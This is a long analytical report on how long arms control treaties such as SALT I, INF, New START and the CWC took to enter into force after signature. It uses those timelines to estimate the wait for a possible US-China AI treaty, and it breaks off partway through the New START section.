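# How long arms control treaties take to enter into force after signature, and what that means for an AI treaty

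## What happens between signing a treaty and being bound by it

Arms control treaties are agreements in which states accept limits on the weapons they build, keep, test or deploy. Since the late 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union (later Russia) have signed several on nuclear missiles and warheads, and much larger groups of states have signed others on the spread of nuclear weapons, chemical weapons and nuclear testing. States usually aren't bound by a treaty when they sign it. Legislatures first have to approve the text, and governments then have to confirm to one another that they accept it. The treaty takes legal effect only when the conditions written into it are met, and some signed treaties have never taken effect.

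An AI treaty, a binding agreement between states that limits the development of advanced AI, would probably have to go through the same process. No such treaty exists, so any estimate of how long one would take to bind the United States and China after they signed it has to rely on arms control, where the United States has repeatedly reached agreements with a rival and then needed its own Senate to approve them. The wait matters more if the technology being limited changes quickly, because a treaty can go out of date after it is signed but before it enters into force.

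### The steps in order

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) sets the rules for making treaties and lets states choose how they commit themselves. Under Article 12, a state commits itself by signature alone if the negotiators agreed that it should. Under Article 14, if they agreed on ratification instead, the state commits itself only when it ratifies. Arms control treaties normally require ratification, which gives each government time to seek domestic approval.

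A state endorses a treaty's text by signing it. Signature fixes the wording, so neither side can later change the terms in its favour without the other's agreement. It also creates one interim duty, discussed below.

Next the government submits the treaty to whichever body has to approve it. In the United States the president does this "at a time of his choice", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Arms Control and Nonproliferation* (2025), a catalogue of treaties by the research arm of the US Congress. The United States signed the Arms Trade Treaty, on sales of conventional weapons, in 2013, and the treaty reached the Senate in December 2016. Because there is no deadline, a president who doubts that the Senate will approve a signed treaty can delay submitting it indefinitely.

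Domestic approval comes next, and people often confuse it with ratification, which is the state's formal confirmation to the other parties that it accepts the treaty as binding. In the United States, the Constitution requires the Senate's approval, called advice and consent, before the president may ratify a treaty by signing an instrument of ratification. The president may still decline to ratify. A president who dislikes the conditions that senators have attached can resubmit the treaty or let the matter drop.

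Under Article 16 of the Vienna Convention, a state establishes its consent to be bound by exchanging or depositing its instrument of ratification, unless the treaty provides otherwise. In a two-party treaty, the governments exchange instruments. In a treaty with many parties, each state deposits its own with the depositary, the government or organisation that receives and records them. A government can therefore complete its domestic approval process and still withhold the instrument as leverage, as Russia did with START I.

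The last step is entry into force, the date from which the treaty legally binds its parties. Almost every treaty has a clause that sets this date. A two-party treaty usually enters into force when the parties exchange instruments of ratification. A larger treaty may require a certain number of ratifications, or ratification by particular named states, and may add a waiting period. If the treaty has no such clause and the negotiators made no other arrangement, the default rule in Article 24 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires every negotiating state to consent to be bound before the treaty enters into force.

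Under the Vienna Convention, a state that has ratified a treaty is a "contracting state" and becomes a "party" only once the treaty is in force for it. Article 26, which requires states to perform their treaties in good faith, applies only to treaties in force. The 1996 test ban treaty is not in force, so the states that have ratified it are still only contracting states.

Each country completes these steps one after another, but two countries can work through them at the same time. A two-party treaty therefore takes as long to enter into force as the slower government needs to finish them.

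### Who has to approve

In the United States, two-thirds of the senators present have to vote for the treaty. If all 100 are present, that means 67 votes, so 34 senators can stop it.

Senators can halt a treaty well before it reaches a vote. It goes first to the Committee on Foreign Relations, which may report it to the full Senate or do nothing. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Consideration of Treaties* (2026), a treaty that is not reported stays with the committee from one Congress to the next until the Senate disposes of it or agrees to send it back. If the committee has reported a treaty but the Senate has not finished with it when a Congress ends, the treaty returns to the committee, which has to report it again. Required waiting periods account for very little of the time a treaty spends in the Senate. A treaty has to lie on the calendar for one day, and the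 Senate often waives even short delays like this by unanimous consent.

Senators can also attach conditions, each by a simple majority. Many concern only relations between the Senate and the president, but others change what the country has promised and have to go back to the other government. When the Foreign Relations Committee considered SALT II, it sorted conditions into three groups: those the Soviet Union did not need to be told about, those it had to be told about, and those it had to accept explicitly. If a condition needs explicit acceptance, the timetable depends on the other side, and the negotiation may reopen. However, the Senate approves most treaties with no formal conditions.

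For most of the period covered here, the Presidium of the Supreme Soviet, a small standing body of the national legislature, ratified the Soviet Union's treaties. In a one-party state, its vote followed a decision the leadership had already made. Ratification in Russia has been less predictable since 1991. Both chambers of parliament, the State Duma and the Federation Council, pass a federal law on ratification, which the president signs and which can include conditions. The START II law, for instance, barred the treaty from entering into force until the United States had approved several other agreements.

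In China, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, the permanent body that acts for the legislature between its yearly sessions, decides whether to ratify a treaty. The president then ratifies it in accordance with the committee's decision. The committee is very unlikely to vote a treaty down, but ratification can still be slow. *Signed but Not Sealed* (Andersson Sundén, Sánchez García and colleagues, 2026), an analysis from Uppsala University, traces Chinese delays to strategic calculation and to back-and-forth between the foreign ministry, the military and other agencies. If this is right, most of the delay happens out of public view before the Standing Committee meets, and outsiders would have little basis for predicting its length.

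The same analysis examined why states sign agreements that they then fail to ratify. Of the 128 arms control agreements in its dataset, the Arms Trade Treaty had the most signatories that had not ratified it, at 33, though more recent United Nations records put the number at 25. The researchers tested whether the gap between signatures and ratifications was related to the number of verification mechanisms in an agreement, its procedures for compliance and disputes, or whether it had two parties or many. They found no statistically significant relationship with any of these, and agreements with more verification had, if anything, slightly smaller gaps. They attribute the gap to domestic politics instead, and call the US Senate's two-thirds rule the highest bar among democracies.

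The political explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence for the null result. Andersson Sundén and colleagues' study came out of an intensive two-day research event, and they relied on earlier literature and individual cases for the point about politics because their dataset could not test it. They also recorded which states had ratified, not how long ratification took. Their finding therefore gives some reason to doubt that clever drafting would help an AI treaty get through legislatures more easily, but it doesn't show how long ratification would take.

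### What a signatory already owes

Signature has some legal effect even before a state is bound by the treaty. Under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention, a state that has signed subject to ratification must refrain from acts that would "defeat the object and purpose" of the treaty. This duty lasts until the state makes clear that it does not intend to become a party. A state that has already ratified has the same duty until the treaty enters into force, provided that entry into force "is not unduly delayed".

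This obligation is much weaker than the treaty's own limits. Suppose that an AI treaty capped the computing power a developer could use to train a model. A government that had signed it and then allowed a training run above the cap would not breach the cap, because the cap would not yet bind it. The other side could complain only that the run defeated the purpose of the whole treaty, and the Convention has no test for that. A crash programme to finish the systems that the treaty meant to prevent might qualify, but one more large model probably would not. This gap is tolerable for missiles, because a state that builds extra ones during the wait can destroy them later. It is harder to see how a state would undo an AI capability that its companies had already developed and copied.

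Verification usually has to wait for entry into force as well. The test ban treaty's interim commission, for example, already runs most of the planned monitoring stations, but it has no legal authority to verify compliance and cannot launch on-site inspections until the treaty enters into force.

A signatory that has not ratified a treaty can also leave easily. Its interim duty ends once it makes clear that it does not intend to become a party, and no legislature has to vote on the decision. In April 2019, for example, President Trump announced at a National Rifle Association meeting that the United States would withdraw from the Arms Trade Treaty, which it had never ratified.

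How far Article 18 binds the United States is also somewhat unclear, because the country has never ratified the Vienna Convention. *International Law and Agreements* (Mulligan 2023), a legal survey for Congress, reports that American courts and the executive branch generally treat the Convention as a statement of customary international law, which binds states through their settled practice. It also cites Stephen Rademaker, a former State Department official, who told a 2016 Senate hearing on the test ban treaty that in the Senate's opinion the Convention departs from customary law in important respects. The Convention applies only to treaties concluded after it entered into force in January 1980, so the duties of a signatory to SALT II, signed in 1979, rested on customary law.

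States that want a stronger commitment than Article 18 provides can use Article 25 to apply a treaty, or part of one, provisionally while they wait for ratifications. But a state can normally end this arrangement by notifying the others that it does not intend to become a party.

### Three American legal forms

An international agreement can bind the United States without being a treaty under American law. A treaty in that sense needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators present. A congressional-executive agreement needs simple majorities in both houses of Congress, which is how Congress approved part of SALT I in 1972. The president concludes an executive agreement without submitting it to the Senate as a treaty, often on his own constitutional authority, as with the 1963 agreement that set up the hotline between Washington and Moscow.

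Mulligan cites estimates that more than 90 percent of American international agreements have taken forms other than treaties. Arms control agreements have mostly gone to the Senate as treaties, partly because the Arms Control and Disarmament Act forbids the government to commit the country to limiting its armaments except through the treaty power or with further legislation from Congress. The second option allows for congressional-executive agreements. When the Senate approved START I, it tried to narrow that option by declaring that it would consider militarily significant limits only as treaties, but this declaration of intent did not amend the law.

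### The treaties that supply the record

Nine treaties, counting the two SALT I agreements as one, cover most of the ways in which this process has gone well or badly. Their limits, as the Congressional Research Service catalogue describes them, were these:

- **NPT (1968).** The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty bars states without nuclear weapons from acquiring them, and commits the five recognised nuclear powers not to help others get them and to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.
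- **SALT I (1972).** The Interim Agreement froze American and Soviet launchers for long-range land-based and submarine-based missiles, while the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty restricted each side's defences against such missiles to two sites.
- **SALT II (1979).** This treaty would have held each side to 2,400 long-range missile launchers and heavy bombers, falling to 2,250.
- **INF (1987).** The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty required the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between about 300 and 3,400 miles.
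- **START I (1991).** The first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty limited each side to 6,000 long-range nuclear warheads, as its counting rules reckoned them, on 1,600 missiles and bombers.
- **START II (1993).** Its successor would have cut each side to between 3,000 and 3,500 warheads and banned land-based intercontinental missiles that carry more than one.
- **CWC (1993).** The Chemical Weapons Convention bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons and requires states to eliminate the plants that make them.
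- **CTBT (1996).** The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty would prohibit every nuclear explosion, for any purpose.
- **New START (2010).** This treaty capped the United States and Russia at 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each, on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers.

SALT II, START II and the CTBT never entered into force.

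## How long each treaty took, and how to count it

The signature-to-force lag is the number of days from a treaty's signature to its entry into force. The count depends on which events mark the start and the end. A poor choice can add months to the lag or make a failed treaty look like a success.

For a two-party treaty, the count starts on the day both leaders sign. States sign a multi-party treaty over months or years, so its count starts when it opens for signature, which can be well after negotiators adopt the text. *Evolution of Treaties* (Bennett 2025), a study of how states make arms control treaties, dates the CWC's adoption to 3 September 1992. The convention opened for signature 132 days later, so counting from adoption would add 132 days to its lag.

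The count ends at entry into force, because ratification alone may have no effect. The United States and Russia both ratified START II, but they never exchanged instruments of ratification, so neither was ever bound by it.

A multi-party treaty can also be in force for years without binding a particular state. The Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of chemical and biological weapons in war, dates from June 1925 and entered into force in February 1928, but the United States ratified it only in 1975. The time from signature to entry into force is therefore the shortest wait that any party to a multi-party treaty faced. For an AI treaty, the important date is when it binds the countries where the leading developers work, which could be much later than its entry into force.

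The U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* in its official history records that the United States and the Soviet Union signed two SALT I accords, the ABM Treaty and the Interim Agreement, on 26 May 1972. Both entered into force on the same day that October. This report counts them once because they came out of a single negotiation and have the same dates. Counting them separately would raise the share of treaties in force within a year from three of nine to four of ten.

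The day of signature is day zero. The table lists the nine treaties from fastest to slowest. Most of the dates come from *Arms control and disarmament agreements* (2021), an annex to the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). The official texts of the *Interim Agreement* (1972) and the *Treaty on Elimination of Intermediate-Range and Shorter-Range Missiles* (1987) confirm the dates for SALT I and INF, respectively. The U.S. Department of Defense gives the same dates for New START, and *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (2025), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, gives both dates for the CWC.

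| Treaty | Type | Signed or opened for signature | Entered into force | Lag in days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I | Two-party | 26 May 1972 | 3 October 1972 | 130 |
| INF | Two-party | 8 December 1987 | 1 June 1988 | 176 |
| New START | Two-party | 8 April 2010 | 5 February 2011 | 303 |
| NPT | Multi-party | 1 July 1968 | 5 March 1970 | 612 |
| START I | Two-party | 31 July 1991 | 5 December 1994 | 1,223 |
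| CWC | Multi-party | 13 January 1993 | 29 April 1997 | 1,567 |
| SALT II | Two-party | 18 June 1979 | Never | No end date |
| START II | Two-party | 3 January 1993 | Never | No end date |
| CTBT | Multi-party | 24 September 1996 | Not in force in October 2026 | No end date |

The CWC took twelve times as long as SALT I to enter into force. Treaties on the same subject also differed. START I and New START both limited long-range missiles, bombers and warheads, but START I took four times as long, mainly because the Soviet Union broke up five months after signing it.

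### Errors in published dates

Anyone who repeats this exercise from secondary sources will find wrong dates. Bennett's study lists treaty dates in both an annex and a bibliography, and the two lists differ. For the CWC's entry into force, the annex gives 1 April 1997 and the bibliography gives the correct date, 29 April. For New START, the annex gives the correct date, 5 February 2011, and the bibliography gives 2 May 2011, probably because Americans write 5 February as 2/5, which Europeans read as 2 May. The bibliography also has the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines entering into force six months before negotiators adopted its text.

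The CWC takes effect 180 days after the 65th state deposits its instrument of ratification, according to the entry-into-force clause reproduced on the U.S. State Department's *Article XXI* page. *Chemical Weapons Convention enters into force* (Herby, 1997), written for the Red Cross, reports that Hungary made that deposit on 31 October 1996, which puts entry into force on 29 April 1997.

A four-week error hardly matters for a lag of more than four years, but the New START error does. If New START had entered into force on 2 May 2011, its lag would be 389 days instead of 303, and two of the nine treaties instead of three would have entered into force within a year of signature.

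Other sources give the wrong signing date. An online encyclopaedia's entry, *INF Treaty*, says Reagan and Gorbachev signed on 7 December 1987, a day early. *Negotiating Stability* (Cortino, 2025), an essay on a training programme for arms control negotiators, gives 2011 as the year New START was signed. With the correct date of entry into force, that would make the lag five weeks at most.

### Why the treaties that arrived give the wrong average

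Only six of the nine treaties have a lag that can be averaged. The mean lag is 669 days, and the median, halfway between New START and the NPT, is about 458 days, or fifteen months. Someone who saw only the median might conclude that a signed arms control treaty typically takes a little over a year to bind its parties.

An average of only the treaties that entered into force is the wrong figure for a newly signed treaty, because nobody knows at signature whether it will ever enter into force. For example, the United States and Russia signed START II on 3 January 1993, and the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) opened for signature ten days later. A forecaster at the end of that month might reasonably have expected START II to enter into force first, since it needed two ratifications and the CWC needed 65. The CWC entered into force in 1997. START II still had not done so in June 2002, more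 than nine years after signature, when Russia declared that it would no longer be bound by it. The average includes the CWC and leaves out START II, even though a forecaster in 1993 would have had to consider both.

One way to include the three treaties that have not entered into force is to rank them as slower than the six that did. A mean can't be calculated this way, because treaties such as SALT II have no final lag to average, but a median only requires the treaties to be in order. The median of all nine is START I's 1,223 days, or about three years and four months, which is nearly 2.7 times the median of the six that entered into force.

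The new median isn't very stable either. No treaty has a lag between the NPT's 612 days and START I's 1,223, so small changes to the list can move the median a long way. Removing one of the failures lowers it to about 918 days, and removing two lowers it to 612. Removing SALT I instead raises it to 1,395 days. I would not read much into the exact figure. With only nine treaties, "between two and four years" is about as precise as the estimate can be.

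The median of 458 days measures how long the wait lasted for treaties that eventually took effect. A forecaster who uses it also needs the chance that a treaty takes effect at all. Six of the nine treaties took effect, three of them in less than a year, so one signed treaty in three was binding within a year. Counting only the six that took effect raises that share to half, which makes the process look faster and more reliable than it was.

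Treaties that never entered into force are easy to miss because reference lists often omit them. The Congressional Research Service catalogue discusses SALT II and START II in its text, but its summary table of nineteen treaties omits both, as well as START I. The only two-party treaties in that table are the ABM Treaty, INF and New START, so a researcher sampling from it would find that every two-party treaty entered into force within a year. SIPRI lists START II and notes that it never took effect, but has no entry for SALT II. Bennett chose ten treaties to study partly for their ratifications and their record of compliance. This is a sensible way to study how successful treaties come about, but nine of the ten entered into force, so the list would be a poor guide to how often signed treaties fail.

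### The share in force after each interval

A government worried about what AI systems could do next year needs to know the chance that a treaty signed today will be in force by a particular date, and a median is of little use for that. The nine treaties give a rough estimate. The newest dates from 2010, so all nine can be counted at every interval below.

| Time since signature or opening | All nine | Two-party | Multi-party |
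|---|---|---|---|
| Six months | 2 of 9 (22%) | 2 of 6 | 0 of 3 |
| One year | 3 of 9 (33%) | 3 of 6 | 0 of 3 |
| Two years | 4 of 9 (44%) | 3 of 6 | 1 of 3 |
| Five years | 6 of 9 (67%) | 4 of 6 | 2 of 3 |

No treaty in the set entered into force more than five years after signature.

Three of the two-party treaties took effect within ten months of signature. Three others were still not in force after a year, and of those only START I ever took effect. A two-party treaty that is not in force after a year has probably run into a political obstacle, since the formal steps take much less time. Its chances of taking effect are then worse than they were at signature, although three cases are only suggestive evidence.

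None of the three multi-party treaties entered into force within a year of signature. The CWC could not have, because its terms required at least two years between opening for signature and entry into force, however quickly states ratified. Three cases are too few to conclude much about other multi-party treaties. Even if one in three entered into force within a year, a sample of three would contain none that did about 30 percent of the time. Five years after signature, two-thirds of the treaties in each group were in force.

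### Three more treaties as a check

Adding three other arms control treaties shows how far these results depend on the choice of nine.

The Limited Test Ban Treaty bans nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States signed it on 5 August 1963, and it entered into force 66 days later, on 10 October. It was fast partly because it took effect with those three states as its only parties, according to Bennett's database, although 126 states had joined by 2021. It also allowed most underground testing, so the three governments gave up less than they would have under a complete ban.

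The Threshold Test Ban Treaty barred the United States and the Soviet Union from underground nuclear tests above 150 kilotons. They signed it on 3 July 1974, and it entered into force on 11 December 1990, after 6,005 days, or more than sixteen years. It took that long because the US Senate did not approve it until the two governments had agreed on a new verification protocol in 1990. A companion 1976 treaty on nuclear explosions for peaceful purposes entered into force on the same day.

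The Moscow Treaty committed the United States and Russia to cut their deployed long-range warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200 each. Presidents Bush and Putin signed it on 24 May 2002, and it entered into force 373 days later, on 1 June 2003. It contained little to dispute, since it had no verification provisions and Bush had already announced that he would make reductions anyway. Neither country had much reason to hurry, because the cuts weren't due until the end of 2012.

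With these three added, 3 of the 12 treaties (25%) were in force after six months, 4 (33%) after a year, 6 (50%) after two years and 8 (67%) after five. For the original nine, the shares were 22%, 33%, 44% and 67%. The median falls from 1,223 days to about 918. The one-year share stayed at a third partly by luck, because the Moscow Treaty missed the one-year mark by eight days. Otherwise, the share would be 5 of 12.

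The difference between two-party and multi-party treaties holds up less well. With the additions, 3 of 8 two-party treaties and 1 of 4 multi-party treaties entered into force within a year. The Outer Space Treaty, which bars states from placing nuclear weapons in orbit, opened for signature on 27 January 1967 and entered into force 256 days later. Including it raises the multi-party count to 2 of 5, a slightly higher share than for two-party treaties.

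The Outer Space Treaty took effect with five parties and the Limited Test Ban Treaty with three, by Bennett's count, whereas the NPT had 43 and the CWC 87. How soon a treaty takes effect seems to depend more on the number of ratifications it needs than on the number of states that may join it. An AI treaty could be open to every country and still take effect as soon as a few leading AI states had ratified it.

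The comparison treaties also give mixed evidence on whether verification affects how long a treaty takes to enter into force. Weak verification provisions held up the Threshold Test Ban Treaty for years, but the Moscow Treaty had no verification provisions and still took more than twice as long as INF, which had on-site inspections. Similarly, Andersson Sundén and colleagues found no significant relationship between the amount of verification in an agreement and the gap between signatures and ratifications.

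### What nine hand-picked treaties can support

The nine treaties are a small sample and not a random one. Even if they were random, three of nine entering into force within a year would be compatible with a true rate of about 7 to 70 percent, using a 95 percent interval. The real uncertainty is larger because the cases aren't independent. All six two-party treaties were between Washington and Moscow, and several depended on one another. For instance, START II was to build on the reductions in START I, so trouble with the earlier treaty could hold up the later one.

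The set also leaves out every proposal that never became a signed treaty. Bennett's interviewees, who included former negotiators and diplomats, agreed that there must be many but could rarely identify them precisely. The clearest example was a proposed ban on producing fissile material for weapons, which still has no agreed text. Bennett also cites research by the political scientist Jane Vaynman and a co-author, which found that states struggle to control a technology that is widely used and has military and civilian uses that are hard to separate. Bennett names artificial intelligence among the technologies that may have this problem.

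An AI treaty that reached signature would therefore already have cleared an unusually difficult stage, which could lengthen or shorten the wait that follows. The companies and ministries that made it hard to negotiate could then oppose it in the legislatures. But Bennett finds that most successful arms control treaties followed a disaster or an imminent threat of one, and a government alarmed enough to sign an AI treaty might also push hard to ratify it.

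The nine treaties are also poor evidence about China. China was not a party to any of the six two-party treaties, so the set includes no treaty that only the United States and China had to ratify.

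## Winning consent in the US Senate: SALT I, INF, New START and SALT II

A treaty between the United States and China would need the consent of the US Senate, and arms control offers far more evidence about treaty approval in the Senate than in Beijing. SALT I, INF and New START were each pending in Congress for more than two-thirds of the time between signature and entry into force. The Senate received SALT II a week after signature and returned it to the president 21 years later without ever voting on it.

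### The stages and how long each took

When the president transmits a treaty, the Senate normally agrees at once to lift the secrecy its rules otherwise impose on the treaty. The Foreign Relations Committee then holds hearings and drafts the resolution of ratification that senators eventually vote on. The Armed Services and Intelligence committees often hold their own hearings. They cannot formally stop a treaty, but they can persuade the majority leader to delay the debate, as they did with INF.

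According to the Congressional Research Service, floor debate begins with the text of the treaty, which senators can amend by simple majority, and then moves to the resolution of ratification, to which they can attach conditions. If senators amend the text, the other government must accept the change or the treaty fails, so 51 senators can endanger a treaty without voting against it. Many conditions bind only the president, so supporters of a treaty tend to fight amendments to the text and give way on conditions.

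Senators can debate a treaty without a time limit unless they vote for cloture, which allows at most 30 more hours. Cloture takes 60 votes, fewer than the 67 a treaty needs if all 100 senators vote, so if a treaty has enough support, its opponents can delay it for days but cannot block it by prolonging debate. A motion to postpone a treaty indefinitely, which disposes of it for good, needs a two-thirds vote, as approval does, so senators who dislike a treaty find it easier to leave it in committee.

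The table shows how many days each treaty spent at each stage. The SALT I column follows the ABM Treaty, which went only to the Senate. The ABM Treaty's 61 days after the Senate vote include the wait for both houses to approve the Interim Agreement.

| Stage | SALT I | INF | New START | SALT II |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signature to transmittal | 18 | 48 | 35 | 7 |
| Transmittal to committee report | 51, including the next stage | 80 | 141 | 147 |
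| Committee report to Senate vote | Counted above | 43 | 82 | No vote; Carter asked for a delay after 45 |
| Senate vote to entry into force | 61 | 5 | 45 | Never |
| Total | 130 | 176 | 303 | No end date |

Floor debate took up very little of this time. The Senate voted on INF ten days after debate opened and on New START after seven. Before that, 33 days passed between the committee's report on INF and the start of debate, and 75 days passed for New START. Much of the time in committee was also spent waiting. *The New START Treaty* (2010), the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's published hearings, covers nine days of hearings over eleven weeks, although other committees also held sessions.

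The Senate can approve a treaty in two weeks when senators agree on it and want it quickly. The Congressional Research Service's *Treaties and Other International Agreements* (2001) gives the example of the treaty that ended the wartime allies' remaining rights in Germany, clearing the way for reunification. President Bush submitted it on 26 September 1990, and the Senate approved it 98–0 thirteen days later. Most of the delay in the four cases here therefore came from bargaining and scheduling.

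### SALT I: a treaty and a joint resolution

President Nixon sent the two SALT I accords to Congress on 13 June 1972. The ABM Treaty, which had no end date, went to the Senate for a two-thirds vote. The Interim Agreement, which was to last five years, went to both houses for approval by joint resolution, which, like an ordinary bill, needs a simple majority in each.

According to the State Department's report on the accords, the Interim Agreement could take effect only if the ABM Treaty did. The report also records an understanding that, before the accords took effect, neither government would do anything that either accord would prohibit, unless one of them gave notice that it did not intend to proceed. This was a stronger commitment than a signatory's ordinary duty not to defeat a treaty's purpose, because it held both sides to the specific limits they had just negotiated. It was also easy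 to arrange, and governments that signed an AI treaty could copy it if they had a way to control their own developers in the meantime.

The Senate approved the ABM Treaty on 3 August by 88 votes to 2, according to the U.S. Army's *Senate ratifies ABM Treaty*. The two dissenters, James Buckley and James Allen, called the treaty immoral because it gave up a means of defending Americans against nuclear attack. The Congressional Research Service study gives the vote as 83–17, but this is probably a copying error, since the same footnote lists the same count for a treaty on seabed weapons just before it.

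The Interim Agreement took longer, even though it needed only simple majorities. The House passed the joint resolution on 18 August by 330 to 7. In the Senate, Henry Jackson, a Democrat from Washington state, objected that the agreement let the Soviet Union keep several hundred more missile launchers than the United States. The administration answered that American advantages in multiple warheads, bombers, overseas bases and technology made up for the difference. Jackson replied that "you cannot freeze technology", according to a press account reprinted in the Congressional Record (1972), and that technology could not substitute for numbers in a permanent treaty. The administration supported him only after the Foreign Relations Committee had sent the accords to the floor without reservations and he had dropped another proposal that threatened to abrogate the agreement.

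The Senate adopted Jackson's amendment by 56 to 35 on 14 September, according to *Key Vote 92nd Congress*, a page in Voteview's archive of roll-call votes. In the amendment, Congress asked the president to seek a future treaty that would not leave the United States with lower limits on intercontinental forces than the Soviet Union. The amendment did not change the Interim Agreement, so Moscow did not have to agree to it. But the two chambers had now passed different texts, so the House had to vote again. It agreed to the Senate's version by 308 to 4 on 25 September.

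Nixon signed the resolution on 30 September and ratified the ABM Treaty the same day. At the signing he called the process "a cooperative venture" and said he had wanted Congress to reach its own conclusion (*Remarks on Signing a Joint Resolution Approving the Interim Agreement*, 1972). Both accords entered into force on 3 October, when the two governments exchanged their documents.

The route that needed fewer votes was slower. The Senate took 51 days to approve the ABM Treaty, while the Interim Agreement took 109 days to become law because the House also had to act and both chambers had to agree on the same text. Legislators can also add other matters to a joint resolution. In the one approving the Interim Agreement, the U.S. Congress (1972) endorsed passages from a declaration of principles that Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, had signed in Moscow.

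SALT I is weak evidence on whether an agreement that could not win two-thirds of the Senate could still pass by simple majorities in both houses. The final House votes were nearly unanimous, and the Interim Agreement would very probably have passed as a treaty. SALT I does show that an AI agreement would not necessarily move faster because it needed only a majority in each house.

The Jackson amendment also affected SALT II, which set equal ceilings for both sides partly because Nixon's successors knew the Senate would not accept another agreement that allowed the Soviet Union more launchers.

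### INF: a summit as a deadline

The INF Treaty had overwhelming support and still spent four months in the Senate. Reagan and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, signed it on 8 December 1987, and Reagan transmitted it to the Senate on 25 January 1988. The Foreign Relations Committee endorsed it by 17 to 2 on 30 March, after 21 days of hearings and debate (Los Angeles Times, *Senate Panel Approves INF Treaty, 17-2*). Senate leaders had expected the floor debate to start in mid-April, but it began on 17 May.

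A member of the American negotiating team offered one explanation in The Foreign Service Journal (2012). It was an election year. Republicans wanted a treaty that would show the results of Reagan's military build-up, and Democrats wanted the treaty too but did not want to give Vice President George Bush a success to campaign on. In this account, Democrats called the treaty flawed so that they could take credit for repairing it, and demanded concessions on other matters before they would allow a vote. They sent the administration hundreds of questions and asked for the entire negotiating record, which the writer doubts any senator ever read.

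The writer had an obvious interest in seeing the objections as theatre, but contemporary reporting suggests that some of them were serious. By May the leaders of the three committees had four outstanding problems, according to the Los Angeles Times' *INF Pact Debate Put Off in Jolt to Summit Hopes*. The treaty did not firmly define a weapons delivery vehicle. Senators could not tell whether it covered "futuristic" weapons, or whether the United States could detect them. They wanted the administration to commit to modernising its surveillance satellites. And Soviet officials appeared to interpret some inspection provisions differently from the Americans.

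The inspection dispute was about what inspectors could examine. INF banned the SS-20, a mobile Soviet missile with three warheads, but a factory that had made SS-20s also assembled a larger long-range missile that the treaty permitted. Both left the factory in sealed canisters. If American inspectors could not examine the larger canisters, the Soviet Union could ship banned missiles inside them. David Boren, who chaired the Intelligence Committee, said there were "alarming indications" that Moscow was backing away from language the Americans thought was clear.

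Robert Byrd, the majority leader, postponed the debate on 9 May. Secretary of State George Shultz and the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, were already due to meet in Geneva on 11 and 12 May to prepare for a summit, and they spent most of the meeting on inspection. They agreed that American inspectors could X-ray the larger canisters, as the Los Angeles Times' *Way Clear for Final Senate Debate on INF Pact* reported. On 16 May the three committees recommended in writing that the debate go ahead.

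The fix took only about a week because the two foreign ministers already had a meeting scheduled, the Soviet government wanted the treaty, and the question had a technical answer. An AI treaty would probably raise similar questions, such as which parts of a data centre an inspector may enter or which records of a training run a company has to show. If senators found after signature that the treaty left such a question open, and the two governments had no ready way to settle it, the delay could be much longer.

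The other dispute was between the Senate and the president and had almost nothing to do with the Soviet Union. In 1985 the Reagan administration had reinterpreted the ABM Treaty to permit development and testing of space-based missile defences. The administration relied partly on negotiating records that senators had not seen when they approved the treaty in 1972. Many senators feared that a president could do the same with INF, winning their consent under one interpretation and then adopting another.

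Byrd and Joseph Biden sponsored a condition to prevent this. It requires the United States to interpret INF as the president and the Senate both understood it when the Senate consented, unless the Senate consents to a different interpretation or a statute permits one. Arlen Specter, a Republican, argued that presidents would now have to negotiate one agreement with a foreign power and another with the Senate. Byrd said the question mattered more than the treaty. The Senate adopted a compromise version on 26 May by 72 to 27, with 20 Republicans in favour, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Senate Clears Last Big Hurdle on INF Treaty*. Ten attempts to amend the treaty's text had failed during nine days of debate.

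The Senate approved the treaty the next day by 93 to 5. Reagan said in a statement that he still had doubts about whether the interpretation condition was constitutional, but he ratified the treaty anyway (Reagan Library, 1988). Another condition required him to obtain Soviet agreement that certain agreements on the treaty's meaning had the same legal force as the treaty itself. This could have caused a long delay, but the negotiators had already done that work, and the two countries exchanged instruments of ratification five days after the vote.

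The Moscow summit, which opened on 29 May, strongly influenced the date of the vote. Reagan and Gorbachev had hoped to sign a treaty on long-range missiles there. When that proved impossible, INF became the main agreement they could present, and the White House wanted the two leaders to exchange the instruments of ratification in person. Byrd said repeatedly that the summit would not bind the Senate, but he cleared the calendar for the treaty and, when colleagues offered amendments he disliked, threatened that the Senate would miss the date. The negotiator's account in The Foreign Service Journal calls the summit the "forcing event" and says that officials had begun to fear a delay until 1989.

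It is uncertain how much time the summit deadline saved, but weeks is a safe estimate and several months is possible. The treaty passed by 93 to 5, so it would almost certainly have passed later without a summit. However, its few opponents were willing to let the debate run on, and a delay into the autumn would have overlapped with the presidential campaign.

The deadline also gave Senate Democrats leverage. They knew Reagan needed the treaty by a particular weekend, so they could insist on terms he might otherwise have resisted. The Los Angeles Times' *Senate Approves INF Treaty, 93-5* described the interpretation condition as a concession the administration made to get a quick vote. After the dispute ended, the Senate attached the same principle to the arms control treaties that followed.

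The Soviet side did not delay INF after the Senate vote. The Presidium of the Supreme Soviet ratified the treaty the next day, 28 May, and Reagan and Gorbachev exchanged the instruments of ratification on 1 June.

### New START: a vote before the new Congress

New START took 100 days longer than INF to get through the Senate. President Obama and the Russian president, Dmitry Medvedev, signed it in Prague on 8 April 2010. The Foreign Relations Committee held its first hearing three weeks later, before Obama sent the treaty to the Senate on 13 May.

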